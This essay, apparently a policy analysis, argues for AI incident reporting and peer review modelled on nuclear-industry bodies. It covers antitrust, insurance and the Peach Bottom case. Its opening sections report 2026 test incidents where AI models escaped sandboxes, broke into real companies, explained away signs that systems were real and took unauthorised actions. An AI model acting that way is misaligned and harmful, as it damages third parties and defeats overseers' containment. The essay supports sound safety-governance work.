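The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta were nearly the same accident. All of them involved an outside testing firm, Irregular (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026; Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic had spotted the January incident and warned the others within a week, it could probably have prevented its own later incidents and Google's in May. It might also have prevented Meta's, if that happened after January.

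The warning could have briefly reported that a model that was supposed to have no internet access did have it and broke into a real company. It could then have listed three precautions for the next test: checking every connection beforehand, watching the logs while the test runs, and telling the model which systems it may access. Anthropic drew much the same lessons in July. In a nuclear-style system, these precautions would have become recommendations, and a review team would later have asked to see the checks. The report should also have gone to Irregular, because a supplier that works for several developers can repeat one mistake at all of them.

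But Anthropic hadn't noticed the January incident, so it couldn't have reported it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything either. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records. It began searching about 141,000 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. That search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A rule requiring developers to check their test logs within days would therefore have helped more than a rule that only required reporting.

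A warning from Anthropic about misconfigured connections would probably not have prevented OpenAI's incident. OpenAI (2026) explained that its test environment had no direct internet access and that its models got out through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The warning might have made OpenAI watch its tests more closely, but it would not have revealed the flaw. Checking for stray connections would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

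OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin its search two days later, and Anthropic asked other developers to search too. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) followed within a week of Anthropic's announcement. So one company's prompt public statement did much of what an event report is meant to do. This sequence also suggests that the Forum's private channel hadn't already led Anthropic to look.

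The Forum's agreement doesn't clearly cover this kind of accident. A stray connection in a test environment is neither a weakness in the model nor an attack on it. Members could perhaps treat the accident as a capability of concern, since the model did break into a company, but the most useful lesson was about how people had set up the test. Adding a fourth category for failures in testing and daily operations would be a simple improvement.

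Google's case is a good argument for confidential reports. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few leading developers without such a lapse, but Google had known about its incidents since July. Willison (2026) writes that Google disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked, and that it thought they didn't warrant public disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped once it identified the companies as real. A report in July would have come too late to prevent most of the known incidents. Still, nuclear operators call an event that does no harm but easily could have a near miss, and Google could have reported its own to other developers confidentially.

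Early reports will sometimes be wrong about the cause. In July Anthropic described its incidents as mainly operational failures. By September it had concluded that its models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. The Forum's May brief warns against deadlines that assume a company has already finished its analysis. A developer could instead send a few facts within days and a fuller account of the causes weeks later, as long as it sends the first message before it feels ready.

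Some people want more than voluntary reports. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter calling for federal testing standards and disclosure duties. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knew of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and they favour independent verifiers over an industry-run body. That is true of Anthropic, but Hugging Face had announced its break-in a week before OpenAI took responsibility. Their proposal would deal with companies that hide incidents, while event reports are meant for the more common case of a company that would gladly have fixed its tests if another had told it what to check.

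### Chinese and other developers

WANO has Russian, Chinese and Western members, whereas the Forum doesn't even include all the American developers. Elon Musk's xAI isn't a member, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI shares incident data with the industry. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members, and xAI would be an obvious one to start with.

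The Forum has no nationality rule that excludes Chinese companies. It counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders could qualify. The requirements on published risk guidelines and safety research may be harder to meet, but a company that wanted to join could work toward meeting them.

Law and suspicion are bigger obstacles. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control and antitrust law. Meserole also described a threat from foreign rivals that train their models on the answers of American ones, which copies the abilities without the safeguards. The Forum's members exchange information about such threats, but they would probably not do so in front of a company they suspected of posing one.

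American companies may also worry about what a Chinese member would have to tell its government. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba must report unlawful content and misuse of their services to the Chinese authorities. Those rules don't obviously cover an American company's report about a failed test, but few American lawyers would want to rely on that reading. Chinese developers could have similar worries about American members, several of which work closely with the US government.

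Chinese developers have experience worth sharing. Z.ai told the institute that it had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year, had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide, and had a named incident commander with staff on call day and night. This is the company's own account. Other developers could learn from how the drill went without Z.ai revealing anything about how it trains its models.

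The safest things to share are lessons about procedure. A warning to check a test environment for stray connections helps a Chinese developer avoid breaking into an American company, and it reveals nothing about anyone's model. Drill plans, ways to cut off a runaway agent, and mistakes by a testing firm are similarly safe to share. Collections of working jailbreaks, details of unpatched flaws and results of biological weapons tests should stay within a much smaller group. The Forum has already proposed sorting findings from biological safety tests this way, with some made public, some shared with trusted experts and some kept private. Chinese developers could also report to their own regional centre, as WANO's members report to theirs, and the centres could exchange lessons with company details removed.

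After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If a model from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident and help stop it. The channel is much less suited to near misses, because a company would have to tell its own government about every embarrassing test before engineers abroad could learn from it. But the two governments could use their dialogue to agree on a list of safety lessons that companies may exchange directly without breaking export rules.

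## Why nuclear operators comply, and whether AI developers would

Neither INPO nor WANO can fine a member or close a plant. Their members still let inspectors in and answer for what they find.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of why nuclear operators comply. Rees found that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. After the accident, they saw that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin the owners of the best-run one. According to Rees, they also hoped that policing themselves would spare them stricter rules from the NRC. INPO didn't help with the book. According to the consultants Stoneturn, who reviewed nuclear workers' safety in 2011, Rees got INPO's papers from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility subject to federal freedom-of-information law.

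Shared fate explains why utilities would want someone to police the industry. But a utility with a bad plant might still want INPO to police only the others, so INPO needed ways to pressure individual members.

### Grades, premiums and the regulator

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the methods of INPO, which it had studied as a possible model for oil companies. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities into a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and another 40 to 50 percent got a 2. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others immediately. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy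 Award.

Stoneturn summarises Rees's account of these meetings as "management by embarrassment". When a plant's managers resist, INPO goes directly to the chief executive, who can replace them. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at the company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal units. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

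Bad grades also cost money. American plants insure themselves against damage and lost output through an industry mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charges less to sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight. None had tried, and the Deepwater Horizon commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. The NRC backs up both INPO and NEIL, with full-time inspectors at every plant and the power to order a shutdown.

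### Peach Bottom

The documents on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania complicate its usual use as proof that peers can discipline a member. In January 1988, John Austin, president of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board setting out the history of the case (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO reported that the plant's performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Managers were defensive at the meeting that followed, so Pate wrote again, sent a team back and met the company's two top executives privately. In late 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to a 4. Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that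 operators were sleeping on shift. Staff later told the company's investigators that people had played video games and had rubber-band fights in the control room, and that everyone in it had once been asleep at the same time.

According to Pate, six engineers brought about the shutdown, not INPO's warnings. The company had hired them from General Electric in late 1986 to improve professionalism on shift. They told the company's managers what they saw and, when that had no effect, told the NRC. The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order, but Pate credited the engineers even though he had every reason to credit INPO. The commission also reported that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting one.

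INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut and Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart it. A five-member industry panel that INPO had formed told the company that head office was also to blame. That October, the chief executive asked an INPO team, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In a letter in January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

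Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new issues of substance. Five days later he resigned, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a local watchdog group. That September the NRC (1988) confirmed that its fine on the company was the largest ever for a utility.

INPO helped remove the head of a company, which few regulators would attempt. But this came three years after its first warning, and by then the NRC had already closed the plant. AI developers release several generations of models in three years. The General Electric engineers achieved in months what INPO's visits had not achieved in two years, which is a good argument for letting contractors and junior staff at AI companies report problems over their managers' heads.

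WANO has less leverage because its members answer to many different regulators and insure their plants under many different national arrangements, so it can't count on one NRC or one NEIL to back it. Nuclear Plant Journal reported that after Fukushima, WANO began giving each plant a numerical grade, which chief executives receive in confidence. In 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, said that the association should publish its reviews, but the incoming chairman, Jacques Regaldo, ruled this out in an interview with Dalrymple the next year. WANO's gentler pressure still has some effect. Regaldo said that every reactor now reported events, including some that had never reported any before.

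A body of American AI developers could in principle acquire INPO's powers, but one that included Chinese developers would probably be limited to WANO's.

### Would the same pressures work on AI developers?

Nuclear operators have seen one accident hurt companies on other continents. Camacho notes that Fukushima halted the nuclear revival many had hoped for in the United States and spurred Germany to close its plants. AI developers have had no comparable shock. Customers who lose trust in one company's model can quickly switch to another's, so a modest accident may even help competitors. A disaster, however, could bring laws that hurt every developer. Utilities learned that they shared a fate only after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the AI equivalent might not be as mild.

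Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to peer review among AI developers. Most American utilities in 1979 had their own territories, so a chief executive gained little from another utility's bad grade and might lend staff to help fix the plant. AI chief executives compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. Competitors could exploit a bad grade, and it would probably leak. The Deepwater Horizon commission suggested that oil companies report their audit scores to their own boards and insurers. This would suit AI better than sharing grades among chief executives, because directors can dismiss a chief executive and don't compete with the company.

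AI developers have no mutual insurer like NEIL, though a law could create the need for one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes work on nuclear liability as a precedent. Nuclear law makes the operator liable for an accident, often caps the amount, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. With a similar law for AI, an insurer could charge developers with good reviews less. But NEIL spread its risk over 26 utilities with 104 reactors. A mutual of six AI companies might cover a stolen model or a long outage, but it could hardly cover a catastrophe, and it would have few past accidents to base premiums on.

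The United States also has no agency that licenses AI developers and keeps inspectors on their premises. The government can delay a model by other means, such as export controls, but it would first have to learn that something was wrong. Peach Bottom suggests that this gap matters a great deal, since Philadelphia Electric left the problems INPO described unfixed for as long as the plant could keep running.

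Developers also disagree about what safe practice is, and a company can dismiss a bad grade if it rejects the standard behind it. INPO faced some of the same difficulty. It established its inspection process a few years after its founding, once it had studied what to inspect and how, so an AI association wouldn't need a finished standard when it launched. But INPO was studying a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites, while an AI association would have to revise its standard as fast as its members changed their models.

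### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

Some critics think differences like these justify dropping the comparison. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argued that the two technologies are very different and that talk of AI as an existential threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists the common objections: AI has uses across the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, the technology changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks.

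Most of these objections concern arms control or an IAEA for AI. An association whose members invite inspectors in has much less need to detect hidden software, and WANO already works with companies rather than states. The speed of AI development and the disagreement about its risks are more serious problems for peer review.

Hatz replies that a comparison can also be useful for the differences it reveals, such as when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it defends the research better than the proposals. Even after learning that AI companies' grades would leak, anyone founding an association still has to find another way to give a bad grade consequences.

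### Oil companies and reactor start-ups

The oil industry, which is more competitive than nuclear power, has already tried to adapt INPO's model. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill urged oil companies to create a safety institute that would inspect its members as INPO does. It expected companies to object that inspectors might see trade secrets, that joint safety work might lead to antitrust claims, and that the technology kept changing. AI developers could raise the same objections. The commission also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for the industry and had opposed stronger safety rules.

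The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the API anyway. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) found that the Center was still not fully independent, although it belonged to the API's technical side and was separate from the lobbyists. Its members accounted for about 60 percent of production in federal waters, and companies could drill there without joining. In 2016, another National Academies report had called for an independent body with compulsory membership. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," the Center's director replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, adding that everyone could use the Center's tools.

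The Center has done useful work by sharing safety data among its members, publishing guidance and setting up the process for accrediting auditors, and a much lower fee has attracted smaller companies. But the reform that the National Academies considered potentially the most significant was the regulator's legal requirement that every offshore company run a safety management system and, later, have accredited outsiders audit it. Companies could have adopted the same system voluntarily before the spill, but they had not fully embraced it. Ten years after the spill, their commitment was still uneven, even though the law now required the system.

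The oil industry therefore gained a forum for sharing good practice, but without INPO's power over its members. The Frontier Model Forum, which has announced no sanctions, is in a similar position.

INPO itself struggles to attract companies that don't yet need it, such as most of the reactor start-ups in the Department of Energy's pilot programme. The former NRC official Scott Morris told Camacho that businesses question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit. INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more reactor companies by April 2026, but talking to INPO is a much smaller commitment than hosting its inspectors.

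TerraPower went further, announcing on 21 July that INPO had accepted it as an operating member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). The company had received an NRC construction permit in March, begun building a plant in Wyoming in April, and planned to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. So TerraPower joined once it had a plant at stake and a regulator to satisfy. It will also need insurance, and Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. One company doesn't prove much, but a young AI developer might join a peer review body for similar reasons, for example because a government customer or an insurer asked whether it was a member.

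### What competitors may agree on

Few utilities competed with each other in 1979, so their safety meetings hardly looked like collusion. Safety meetings between AI executives could, because the executives would be competitors discussing their products.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or agree to limit output. Courts are usually more lenient about shared technical standards and exchanges of information, and weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to violate antitrust law. An AI developer's report about a stray internet connection in a test environment seems similar. But good intentions aren't a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as necessary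 for public safety.

An AI association would probably face little antitrust risk for giving advice, but much more for arranging joint action. Reviewers from three developers could tell a fourth that its tests finish too late, and the fourth could then decide on its own to delay a release. If all four agreed to hold back their next models for 60 days, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell. The association would need a lawyer at its meetings and a rule against discussing prices, customers or release dates.

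Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can probably exchange event reports under present law but would want protection before agreeing to a joint pause. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers regard the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors. People can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, but the suit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage private meetings, including harmless ones.

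Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for peer reviews and event reports.

### Adding compulsion

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and others have proposed a stricter design, a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. FINRA writes rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve, and it can fine or expel firms that break them. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so they can't avoid a rule by resigning.

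This would supply much of what AI lacks. Developers would have to belong whether or not they felt they shared a fate. Government supervision could also help with antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix their members' commission rates without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those rates.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be controlled by industry, like FINRA, but without government oversight it would lack what makes FINRA's members comply. FINRA's approach also discourages candour, because its examiners look for violations and a company that expects a fine will speak through its lawyers. Nuclear power partly avoids this problem by leaving candid advice to INPO and orders to the NRC. An AI peer review body could work alongside a FINRA-style organisation in the same way, as long as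 its reviewers didn't pass on everything they heard.

The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they must choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. The accord does include SpaceX and Nvidia, which don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

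The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a discouraging precedent for voluntary oversight. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let big investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market.

Many people would also object to a compulsory body if the industry ran it. The largest companies could write rules that suit themselves and cite the body to argue against tougher laws. Something like this happened with toxic ash from coal power stations. The utilities offered a voluntary plan for handling it, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Jack Devanney, a critic of INPO, writes that the big utilities control it and have little reason to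 welcome new competitors, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. A small AI developer could make the same complaint about a body that OpenAI and Google dominated.

The usual reply is that governments can't do the work alone. The commission doubted that regulators would match the industry's expertise, partly because they can't match its salaries. INPO, by contrast, pays its staff what the industry pays. Rees also found that although INPO's board members come from the industry, they rarely overrule its staff. This is a good argument for having an industry body alongside a regulator, but it is much weaker if the regulator then cuts its own inspections, as the NRC plans to do.

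Publishing the grades would make it easier to see whether an industry body was protecting its members. A 1985 report commissioned by the utilities recommended that INPO name its best plants and those needing special attention. According to Stoneturn, this was the only recommendation the industry rejected, and INPO fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its assessments private. Stoneturn suggested that the plants' owners publish the findings themselves, as the owner of the Columbia plant in Washington state had recently done after a poor rating. An AI developer could do the same, leaving out anything that would identify the engineers who spoke to the reviewers.
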